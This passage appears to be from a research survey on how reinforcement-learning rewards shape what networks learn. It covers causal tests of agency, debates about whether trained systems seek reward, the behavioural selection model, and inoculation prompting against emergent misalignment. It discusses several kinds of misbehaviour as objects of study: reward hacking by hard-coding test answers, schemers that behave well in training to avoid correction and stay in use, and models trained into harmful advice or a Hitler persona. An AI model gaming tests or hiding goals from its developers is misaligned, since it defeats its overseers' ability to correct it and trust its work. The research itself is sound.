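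The tasks were small puzzles in which each room showed a key and the agent had to choose the matching door. A wrong choice left it in the same room, and only the last door earned a reward. The researchers trained each learner for 10 million steps, about twice as long as it needed, then changed the correct choice in one room and continued training. They tested three arrangements of decisions: a chain of three, two tasks with the same first step, and two tasks with the same last step. Each arrangement had three possible changes, making nine transfer tasks, which they ran with ten random seeds.

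They compared the auction learner with ordinary PPO and with a version of PPO that had a separate network for each action but kept the normalising sum. All three learned the original tasks at similar speeds. The auction learner adapted fastest in all nine transfer tasks. Its lead was largest when the last decision in the chain of three changed. There it needed 13.9 times fewer samples than PPO, and 6.1 times fewer than PPO with separate networks. (It took twice as long to process each sample, so the saving in time was about half as large.)

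In the chain, the lead grew as the changed decision moved towards the end. When the last door changed, PPO with separate networks became less likely to choose the correct doors in the first two rooms, and then had to relearn those choices. The theory predicts this if failures at the last door also count against earlier choices.

But the theory does not strictly cover these runs. When the last door changes, a learner that still tries the old one stays in the last room. The step that entered the room and the failed attempt to leave it therefore lead to the same state. The feedback signals are then not independent, by Chang and colleagues' own result. They acknowledge that poor runs in these tasks can contain such cycles but treat cycles as special cases, although nearly every run has one early in this transfer task.

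The comparison also changes several things at once. The auction learner has no normalising sum, assigns credit one step at a time, and explores by varying its bids instead of sampling actions from a softmax. A nearly certain softmax policy adapts slowly even when there is only one decision to change, because it rarely tries the alternatives. A cleaner experiment would start with Q-learning with a separate network for each action and add multi-step returns or shared weights one at a time.

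The results also are not evidence against PPO's update rule itself, because Chang and colleagues used PPO to train the bidders. Each bidder has a one-step problem with its own payoff, so no normalising sum or return connects it to the others.

### Forgetting and relearning

Another experiment tested whether learning a second task makes a learner worse at the first. The first task required action A and then C, and the second required B and then D. Both tasks passed through the same middle room, and a marker showed which task was under way. The learners trained on the first task, then the second, then the first again.

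The auction learner relearned the first task more than ten times faster than PPO. PPO with separate networks relearned it about as fast as the auction learner, even though its updates still shared a normalising sum. Separate weights therefore explain the fast relearning as well as independent updates do, and Chang and colleagues conclude that separate weights were probably the main reason. However, PPO had been slow to learn the second task even with separate networks.

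Independence also holds only within a single update. In the burrito table, the change in the value of meat had affected the value of heating by the third burrito. Chang and colleagues accept this and point out that the parts of a learner should come to work together during training.

The mathematics is also limited because it ignores constants, which makes sense for strings of ever-increasing length but not for a particular program on a particular computer. Chang and colleagues therefore call for replacing the yes-or-no test with a measure of how strongly two updates depend on each other. In the doctoral thesis *Neural Software Abstractions*, Chang (2023) presents the same model and caveats, and concludes that machine learning still "lacks a useful mathematical framework" for this kind of independence.

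### Networks that share nearly all their weights

For large language models and similar networks, it is more useful to ask how much an update meant for one situation changes behaviour in others. Several groups have measured this directly.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied two agents that learn action values for Atari games. For one of them, a variant of DQN, a single update on 32 recorded steps changed the preferred action in about 9% of all states. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. A good deal of the change continued after the agent's performance had stopped rising, so most of it was not improvement. It was still useful because it made the agent try different actions. In most games, performance collapsed when the researchers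 removed both this change and the agent's deliberate random actions.

The same experiments help separate the two conditions for dynamic modularity. The DQN variant used single-step credit, which the criterion favours. When Schaul and colleagues trained it on whole returns instead, the amount of change stayed about the same. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. At least for these agents, the network spread the effects of an update much more than the method of assigning credit did.

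*MorphAct* (2026) reports a similar test on a robot policy that handles 65 tasks. The researchers took one gradient step on a single task, measured its effect on the other 64, then restored the original parameters and repeated this for the next task. Each step worsened performance on between 22 and 46 of the other tasks, with a median of 32.

Later updates can add to the damage. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in an agent's value estimates cause unintended changes in its policy, and vice versa. In language models, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that the order of training matters. A model trained on mathematics and then on chat ended up 9.6 points worse at chat than a model trained only on chat. With the order reversed, the loss in mathematics was only 1.3 points.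 *One Step, One Lead* (2026) points out that methods for reconciling gradients mostly compare those from the same step, so they miss interference between successive updates.

Interference does not explain every failure to learn. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined hard problems a model never learned to solve despite occasionally answering them correctly. The gradients from its correct and incorrect answers conflicted no more on these problems than on hard problems it did learn.

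Training might still keep a large model's skills separate by changing different weights for each. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of a model's parameters. But the changed parameters were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and runs with different training data changed many of the same parameters, far more than chance would predict.

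Skills can interfere even when learning them changes different weights. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes a model trained on several subjects at once. Its gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost unrelated throughout training, and different subjects changed largely different weights, yet its performance in mathematics later fell. The paper proposes that this happened because the changed weights lie on the same active routes through the network. In Chang and colleagues' graph, the functions work side by side, each turning a state into a bid, so separate weights are enough to prevent interference. In a deep network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so changing one set of weights can alter the input to another.

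## Learners as systems that respond to the consequences of their actions

Researchers can study a learner without tracing any route through its weights, by changing what its actions lead to, letting it learn again and checking whether it behaves differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

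Under an earlier definition by Orseau and others, a system is an agent if its behaviour is easier to describe by assuming that it serves an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition is based only on what the system actually does, so a rock might qualify. Their own definition depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, and expressing that requires a causal model.

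### A second layer of variables

Like the algorithmic causal model of learning, a mechanised causal graph treats functions as variables, but it usually shows only the result of learning, not each update. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines the ordinary variable's value. Arrows between mechanism variables show which rules depend on others. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed these graphs for games, where a player's strategy depends on the payoffs and the other players' strategies.

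Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ordinary variables form a chain, Choice → Position → Cheese, where Cheese records whether the mouse gets any. The three mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the probability of slipping and the probability of the cheese being on each side.

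If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese and the mouse has time to learn about it.

| Slip probability | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses left | Success if it chooses right | Best rule |
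|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 45% | 55% | Right |

Moving the cheese changes the best rule from going right to going left, so the graph has an arrow from the distribution of the cheese to the decision rule. The mouse learned from earlier trials, so this arrow does not run backwards in time, even though the mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese. The graph also has an arrow from the ice to the decision rule. The last row shows that a small change may have no effect, so an experimenter has to try several changes before concluding that an arrow is missing.

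Both arrows point at the decision rule, but the mouse wants only the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means by cutting links in the graph. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. The cheese arrow survives this test because getting cheese has no further effects in the graph to cut. It must also disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. An arrow that passes both tests is a *terminal* edge. It runs from the mechanism of a goal to the mechanism of a decision, so the tests identify both the goal and the decision.

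The same tests work on the chat model from the start of the report, whose grader rewards warm openings. If the grader rewarded cool openings instead, training would make cool openings more common, so the rule that produces Tone depends on the grader. The idealised learner's rule for Agreement would not change. Tone is therefore a decision aimed at the reward and Agreement is not, even though training also changes how often the model agrees.

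### Changes before and after learning

The mouse changes its rule only if it can learn that the cheese has moved. Hammond and colleagues distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, which happen before the agents choose their policies, from *post-policy* interventions, which happen after. A pre-policy intervention moves the cheese in every trial, so the mouse learns to go left. A post-policy intervention moves it in a single trial after the mouse has settled on its rule, so the mouse still goes right and has only a 30% chance of finding the cheese.

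In Hammond and colleagues' example, a firm uses university attendance as a sign that an applicant works hard. If a lottery decides who goes to university, attendance is no longer evidence about the applicant. A hiring system that takes the lottery into account does best to offer the applicant a job whether or not they attended, but one that had already fixed its rule would keep relying on attendance. In the graph, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable and a post-policy intervention changes an ordinary one. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) keeps this distinction and shows that a set of primitive interventions is enough to express every causal intervention in such a game.

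Reinforcement learning produces a different policy if it runs in a different environment, so the training process is an agent in this sense. The network it produces usually is not an agent, because its parameters no longer change. By this reasoning, users' ratings could shape the GPT-4o update during training, but a later change in what users rated highly would not alter the released network until OpenAI retrained it.

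A frozen network that can see the cheese is a less obvious case. It changes direction when the cheese moves, so its behaviour does respond, but its rule is still to go towards the cheese. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it heads for 75% of the time, the frozen network still walks towards the cheese and gets it in only 25% of trials. A network trained on the new ice would walk away from the cheese and get it in 75% of trials.

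Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat in the same way. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before and makes things worse, so it is not an agent. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It also means that a system can count as an agent very easily, and even the rock does if a plumber picked it to fit the pipe. It is therefore more useful to know which part of the system adapts and what it adapts to.

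### An actor and a critic with different objectives

In Kenton and colleagues' simple actor-critic learner, the actor picks the action that the critic scores highest, and the critic's objective is to make its score match the reward. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, and action B with probability 0.8. An accurate critic scores them 0.3 and 0.8, so the actor picks B. If the probabilities are swapped and both parts learn again, the scores also swap and the actor picks A. But if the critic's scores stay the same after the swap, the actor still picks B. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from the environment to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the environment to the actor's rule.

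The tests therefore find two agents, an actor that aims for a high score and a critic that aims for an accurate prediction. Neither is maximising reward, but the pair as a whole does seem to pursue it. In a later account of incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues write that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the environment and get more reward. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out to Kenton and colleagues that a diagram with only the critic as an agent leads to the wrong conclusion that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that a coarser graph without the critic would describe the pair as one agent that maximises reward.

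Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that the detailed and coarse graphs predict the same action in a one-step problem with two actions, whatever the state and reward probabilities. They also prove that this action maximises reward.

The proof assumes that the critic scores both actions correctly, but the critic's objective doesn't require this, because its error depends only on the action the actor takes. Suppose A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.8, but the critic scores A at 0.3 and B at 0, and the actor always picks A. The critic's prediction for A is as good as it can be, and the actor is picking the action with the highest score, so neither can do better on its own objective by changing alone. The pair gets a reward of 0.3 when it could get 0.8. The single-agent description therefore holds only if something else, such as occasional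 random actions, keeps the critic accurate about actions the actor would not otherwise take.

### A recommender that depends on how users are swayed

A recommender rewarded for clicks may gain by nudging its users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and others proposed rewarding it for predicted clicks instead, with the predictions based on a model of the user's opinions as they were before the recommendation. In their diagram, no path runs from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward. They concluded that the recommender would have no incentive to change those opinions.

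When Kenton and colleagues add the mechanism variables, they find a chain of arrows that was missing from the diagram. It runs from how content sways users to how the system predicts clicks, and from there to the policy. Developers commonly fit a click model to data from past users, whose opinions were already responding to what they saw. Suppose outrage videos turn many moderate viewers into eager clickers. The data then contain many clicks from moderates who received such videos, the click model predicts more of them, and the recommender learns to show outrage videos to moderates. If the videos had no such effect, the data, the predictions and the policy would all be different.

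Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that the recommender can be seen as influencing people in a goal-directed way. The graph alone supports a weaker conclusion, that the policy depends on how easily people are swayed, because it doesn't show the direction or size of that dependence. This conclusion also depends on where the click model comes from. Developers who built a click model without such data could remove the first arrow, but the original diagram would look the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that diagrams of this kind are reliable only if no mechanism other than the decision rules depends on another mechanism. Everitt, Fox and colleagues later adopted a similar condition.

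### What the tests assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct agents and goals under five assumptions. Two concern the learner, which must respond optimally in every situation, including rare ones, and must always break ties the same way, so that its policy never changes without a reason. The third is that an experimenter can replace the rule that sets any variable with any other rule, and that the learner can find out about the change. The fourth is that each agent's decisions lead to its own goals and are separate from those of other agents, and the fifth is that only decisions have terminal edges pointing at them.

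Real training violates the assumption about ties. In the experiments with random rewards, no reply was better than any other, yet Qwen's behaviour changed a great deal, and the direction of the change could depend on the random seed. An experimenter who changed the environment and retrained once might mistake a difference between seeds for a response to the change. Repeating each run with many seeds would help, but the full procedure already requires retraining the learner under every combination of mechanisms. Strictly, measuring a decision rule also takes infinitely many trials after learning has settled. Kenton and colleagues work through their examples by reasoning about the systems, and most people would have to do the same for a large model. The requirement of optimal behaviour is easier to relax. Hammond and colleagues' version of the graph also allows agents that settle for a result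 close enough to the best.

If two agents share a goal, the procedure labels them as one. Jørgensen and colleagues show why this can be a mistake. Suppose two learners each receive a reward of 1 if they both pick option 0, 2 if they both pick option 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick option 1 for both. Two separate learners can get stuck on option 0, because neither gains by switching alone.

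The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermometer with three variables: the blueprint, the finished instrument and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Removing the blueprint makes the instrument the decision, while removing the readings instead makes the instrument the goal. All three descriptions are reasonable, but anyone asking whether part of a training system is an agent must first specify which other parts the graph includes.

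### Which updates produced the behaviour

A mechanised graph can show that a policy depends on certain consequences, but not which updates created this dependence. Kenton and colleagues illustrate why in an appendix, where they derive such a graph from two rounds of learning. A learner picks an option, receives a reward, updates its policy and picks again. In the full graph, the second policy depends on the first choice and the first reward. They then remove that choice and reward and merge the two policies into one variable. This leaves an arrow from the rule that produces rewards to the policy, but the graph no longer includes the particular reward that changed the policy.

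Learners with different baselines or optimisers can therefore have the same graph if they would end up with the same policy in every environment. Jørgensen and colleagues describe this as both a strength and a limitation of their models, which apply whatever algorithm the agents use but do not capture the course of learning. For example, two learners that react to each other may keep changing their policies and never settle on the ones the graph describes. The graph also does not show which computations training has strengthened inside a network, and several could produce the same responses.

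### Adapting within a conversation

The division between an adaptive training process and a fixed network works less well for language models. A learner can respond only to changes it can detect, so the test in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) is whether a system would adapt if it were aware that its decisions had different effects. The mouse needs new trials to find out that the cheese has moved, but a language model can be told, and may then choose left without any change to its parameters.

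*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification of agents into those that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, because the models learn a great deal from people during training and can learn some things from a prompt. They propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, which environmental changes it can cope with, and how easily it takes on a new goal.

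They also announce a result that an agent must have a causal model to adapt. REINFORCE adapts without one, slowly and by trial and error, but the requirement is more plausible for a system that must adjust as soon as it receives information about a change.

A theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues helps to locate the difficulty with frozen models. They first exclude trivial agents, since anything maximises a payoff that never varies. A non-trivial agent must follow different rules in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They then prove that parts with fixed rules cannot combine to form a non-trivial agent if the description of the whole keeps all the information about the inputs to those parts. A frozen language model has a fixed rule for turning text into text. If the description includes the whole conversation as input, the rule stays the same throughout. If it omits earlier messages,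 the same question can get different answers at different times, and the model seems to have changed its policy.

When a deployed model starts to behave differently, one can ask the same network the same question without the earlier messages, stored memories or user profile. If the new behaviour disappears, something in the removed text helped to cause it.

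## Which of a network's computations a reward strengthens

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause starts a process, and a structuring cause is the reason that kind of trigger has that effect. A drop in temperature triggers a furnace, but the electrician who connected the thermostat is the reason the drop starts the furnace and not a fan. When a trained network replies to a prompt, the prompt is a triggering cause and past rewards are structuring causes. Dretske argued that when an animal learns from reward, an internal state gains control of a movement because the state indicates a particular condition.

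Several internal states may be active when a reward arrives, but only some of them helped cause it. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) describes a toy in which coloured balls fall through layers of progressively smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. The toy selects *for* small size, because size determines which balls get through. The result is a selection *of* green balls, but not *for* greenness, because colour has no effect. Likewise, in the toy chat model, the reward selects for warm openings, and agreement becomes more common only because it tends to follow them.

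Sober's distinction is harder to apply inside a network. The reward depends on the network's actions, so two computations that would produce the same actions lead to the same reward. Training selects for the actions, but the computation it strengthens depends on how the update works and on what the network contained beforehand.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward reshapes the computations behind an action, but that the trained system does not therefore seek reward. In one example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as "if the trash detector is active, reach out and grab". Even if the AI later learns that the button changes its future behaviour, Turner sees no reason to expect it to press the button itself, because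 its training has not strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button.

Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner argues that training will not usually produce one, for several reasons. Updates build on the computations a network already has, so thoughts about reward would have to influence some actions before reward could strengthen them. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if it explores thoroughly, and real learners don't try everything. Turner points out that a person who met the theorems' conditions would have to cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Finally, a system that already has other goals has a reason not to press a button that delivers reward. If it wants trash put away, it can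 foresee that pressing the button would make it want button presses instead.

The first premise needs qualification. The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but Turner withdrew this as a general rule in November 2022. To see how the rule can fail, suppose a robot has two active patterns that add to its log-odds of grabbing a piece of trash. "Trash ahead" adds 1 and "this will be rewarded" adds only 0.01, so the probability of grabbing is 73.3%. The robot grabs the trash and learns from an advantage of 1 with a step size of 1.

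| How the network stores each pattern's contribution | Gain for "trash ahead" | Gain for "this will be rewarded" |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Two weights multiplied together | 0.605 | 0.006 |

When each pattern has one weight, a pattern that contributed almost nothing gains as much as the one that produced the action, because the gradient measures what would make the action more likely, not what caused it. When each pattern's strength is the product of two weights, as on a path through two layers, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. If one pattern's weights are both 1 and the other's are both 0.1, the stronger pattern gains 100 times as much. Deep networks are more like the second case, which supports Turner's picture, but only as a tendency.

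### Whether reward can still become the goal

The main objection is that training favours policies with high reward, and a policy that aims at reward should do well. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours robots that seek red objects and robots that seek reward.

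This shows that selection doesn't guarantee reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. When a network trains on many tasks, the goal may be a red object in one and a blue object in the next, while reward is common to all. Every task could then strengthen a pattern that aims at reward, and only a few could strengthen one that seeks red objects. Turner mentions this possibility in the essay, but notes that such training just as strongly favours patterns for doing the tasks themselves.

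Language models raise a second difficulty because they have read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be available to strengthen from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He has since dropped the argument that such thoughts would come too late, and he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser unless someone trains for it.

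Some of the dispute is about words. Turner objected to a talk in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appeared to say that trained policies maximise reward by default. A reader of the essay suggested that Bengio may only have meant that training searches for a policy with high reward, which is true whatever that policy aims at. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees that the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply reward-seeking, but thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely. Järviniemi cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on unit tests (small programs that check whether code works).

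Turner answers that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the program that computes it. Turner says that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which models could edit their own reward function but almost never did so in about 33,000 trials.

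The distinction is useful, but the 2022 definition does not draw it clearly. A model that hard-codes an answer to satisfy a faulty test gets the reward without doing the task, and gives up doing the task without the reward. If it does this reliably, it fits the definition, even if its only goal is to pass tests. To tell the two goals apart, researchers would have to offer the model a choice between passing the tests without reward and getting the reward without passing them. Few published cases of hacking include such a choice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes a hacking model as maximising the reward it receives, including the scores from any monitors that developers add. This fairly describes what training pushes towards, but it does not establish what the model is aiming at.

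### Reward as evidence about what people want

A learner can also treat its reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that evidence covers the situations the designer had in mind, so a robot that meets a type of terrain the designer never considered should be unsure how good or bad the terrain is, and can avoid it. This requires a system built to reason about its designer's intentions, and a policy-gradient update does no such reasoning.

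An ordinary update might still have a similar effect. Alex Mallen and colleagues give an example in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). A well-meaning model loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might make it want to pass tests at any cost, or it might make it believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. Either change would produce the same code in training. If the developers then convinced the model that they did not want hard-coding, a model with the changed belief should stop, but one with the changed goal might not.

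### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and colleagues propose a general way to predict which goals training will produce. They analyze the network in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside it that influence its actions. One way to measure a pattern's influence is to remove it, for example by setting some weights to zero, and see how much the probabilities of the network's actions change. Training selects a pattern if it increases the pattern's influence.

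Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a network that judges the quality of answers. The causal graph, slightly simplified, is

$$\text{actions} \rightarrow \text{tests passed, model's score} \rightarrow \text{reward} \rightarrow \text{influence in deployment} \rightarrow \text{later effects}$$

where "influence in deployment" means that the pattern still affects behaviour once people are using the system. To find out how strongly training selects a pattern, one first works out which actions it would choose, and then follows the arrows to see how much those actions increase its influence.

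When a pattern pursues a goal, the goal's place on the causal graph often shows whether training will strengthen the pattern. A pattern that seeks reward causes its own selection directly. A pattern that seeks a later effect, such as long-term power, needs influence in deployment to get it, so it will also try to earn reward. For other goals, the result depends on how the pattern pursues them. For example, training strengthens a pattern that seeks a high reward number in the log files if its best option is to pass more tests, which raises both the logged number and the actual reward, but not if it edits the files without changing the reward that the update uses.

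Very different goals can therefore produce the same behaviour in training. The table adapts the examples of Mallen and colleagues.

| What the pattern seeks | Training task with a faulty test | Developers credibly offer reward for a harmful act | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Hard-codes the answer | Accepts | Probably does whatever would earn reward there |
| Influence in deployment | Hard-codes the answer | Declines, to avoid correction | Tries to stay in use |
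| A long-term goal of its own | Hard-codes the answer | Declines, to avoid correction | Seeks long-term power |
| Several narrow goals, such as passing tests | Hard-codes the answer | Depends on the goals | Depends on the goals, perhaps much as in training |
| What the developers intended | Writes correct code and loses reward | Declines | Does what the developers intended |

A schemer is a system that has a hidden long-term goal and behaves well in training to keep its influence. Mallen and colleagues call a mixture of narrow goals a kludge. If the mixture covers every kind of reward in training, it can score as well as a single broad goal. The previous section's test of agency, which changes the reward and retrains the system, would not distinguish these systems either, because all of them would end up earning the new reward. How quickly they adapted might be more informative, since a reward-seeker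 that knew about the change could respond at once, while a kludge might need new goals.

If several patterns earn the same reward, selection does not favour any of them, and the result depends on which were likely beforehand. Mallen and colleagues call these starting tendencies implicit priors. One comes from imitating human text during pretraining, which can keep a model from ever trying a rewarded hack, so training may never reach the behaviour with the highest reward. A single broad goal may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, which would favour reward-seekers and schemers. Narrow habits need less reasoning before each action, which would favour kludges. Some researchers think scheming is more likely because many different long-term goals lead to it. One reader objected that the number of possible goals is evidence only if it reflects how likely a neural network is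 to learn each one.

Developers also select among models by testing them and changing the training. An honest offer of reward for a harmful act could expose a reward-seeker, which developers would then correct. A schemer has a reason to pass the same test, so it could go uncorrected.

The model shows well how little rewarded behaviour reveals about goals, but it makes few predictions without assumptions about the priors. It can describe any behaviour, because a system that does X in some situation counts as having the goal of doing X there. It also treats training as one repeated episode, although early training can affect what a network learns later. If early penalties stop a network from trying a certain hack, it may never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward. The starting point also mattered in the random-reward experiments, where the same rewards had different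 effects on different networks.

Mallen conceded in 2026 that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on the goals of advanced systems. A system that thinks about its own goals could revise them in ways that no reward selected. The model also mostly leaves out cultural change. If copies of a system share a memory, ideas can spread through it and alter behaviour without a parameter update. Mallen expects such processes to matter more as AI systems get better at communicating and remembering, as they have for people.

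### The same replies under different instructions

Researchers can test whether the output alone determines what a model learns by keeping the replies the same and changing the prompts. An early example is Jan Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Models that learned to give users insecure code without warning them also began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Other copies were trained on the same insecure code, but the users in their prompts asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. These copies did not show broad misalignment on the standard questions.

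Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. They trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters, and then tested it on other questions. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters. The method is called inoculation because it exposes a model to a request for the unwanted behaviour during training to prevent that behaviour later.

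These experiments used supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given replies, and its update has the form of a policy-gradient update with an advantage of 1 for every given reply. The prompt is part of the situation $s_t$ in the policy-gradient formula, so changing the prompt can change the gradient even when the reply stays the same.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 2% of the time normally and 98% of the time when asked to, and training continues until the rate under the training prompt is 99%. Suppose also that training only strengthens a general tendency towards Spanish, which raises the log-odds by the same amount under every prompt. If the training prompt doesn't include the instruction,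 the log-odds have to rise by 8.5, and the model ends up answering in Spanish 99% of the time without being asked. If the training prompt does include it, they have to rise by only 0.7, and the model ends up answering in Spanish 4% of the time when it isn't asked to.

The instruction's effect depends on its meaning. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three datasets. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model to speak Spanish whenever its prompt was "You are Bob", and that prompt then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A parallel test with "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

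In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method against cheating on code, flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In four of five cases, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

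The fifth case does not fit the explanation based on surprise. Before fine-tuning, none of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B, a base model with no training in following instructions, cheat on code, so by the reasoning above they should not have helped. Yet with two of the four prompts, training only on cheating solutions left the model writing correct code more often than before. The model may instead have learned during training to cheat only when asked.

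### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

A model that has learned to misbehave only when asked can still be prompted to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that would do this. Even the copies trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes were more misaligned than they had seemed. When the question was worded like the training requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

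In another experiment, they trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without this inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies to a specially formatted question. Inoculation reduced this rate to almost zero in most copies, but putting the instruction back in the prompt raised it to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. The copies had evidently learned to respond to the wording of the prompt as well as its meaning.

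The most important test with actual rewards is a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The models learned to hack the reward and also became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers told the models during training that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. This is strong evidence that a model can learn different things from similar rewarded behaviour, depending on how the prompt presents it. Anthropic has since begun to use the method in training Claude.

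The result does not show that all the misalignment was gone. In the same study, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The researchers also rewrote recorded episodes to say that hacking was acceptable and fine-tuned a model on them. This did not prevent misalignment, especially when the model acted as an agent. It seems to matter whether the permission was present when the model wrote its reply or was added afterwards.

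Dubiński and colleagues tested this difference on a smaller scale by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on replies it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time when shown that prompt again, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the replies. Training on a model's own replies also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B. Training DeepSeek on another model's written reasoning as well as its answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may not explain most of that drop, because training on the same reasoning model's answers without the reasoning lowered the rate to 6.3%.

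A general message in training documents may be less effective than a prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model trained first on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and then by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. A model can apparently learn a statement about hacking without applying it when hacking earns a reward.

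### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

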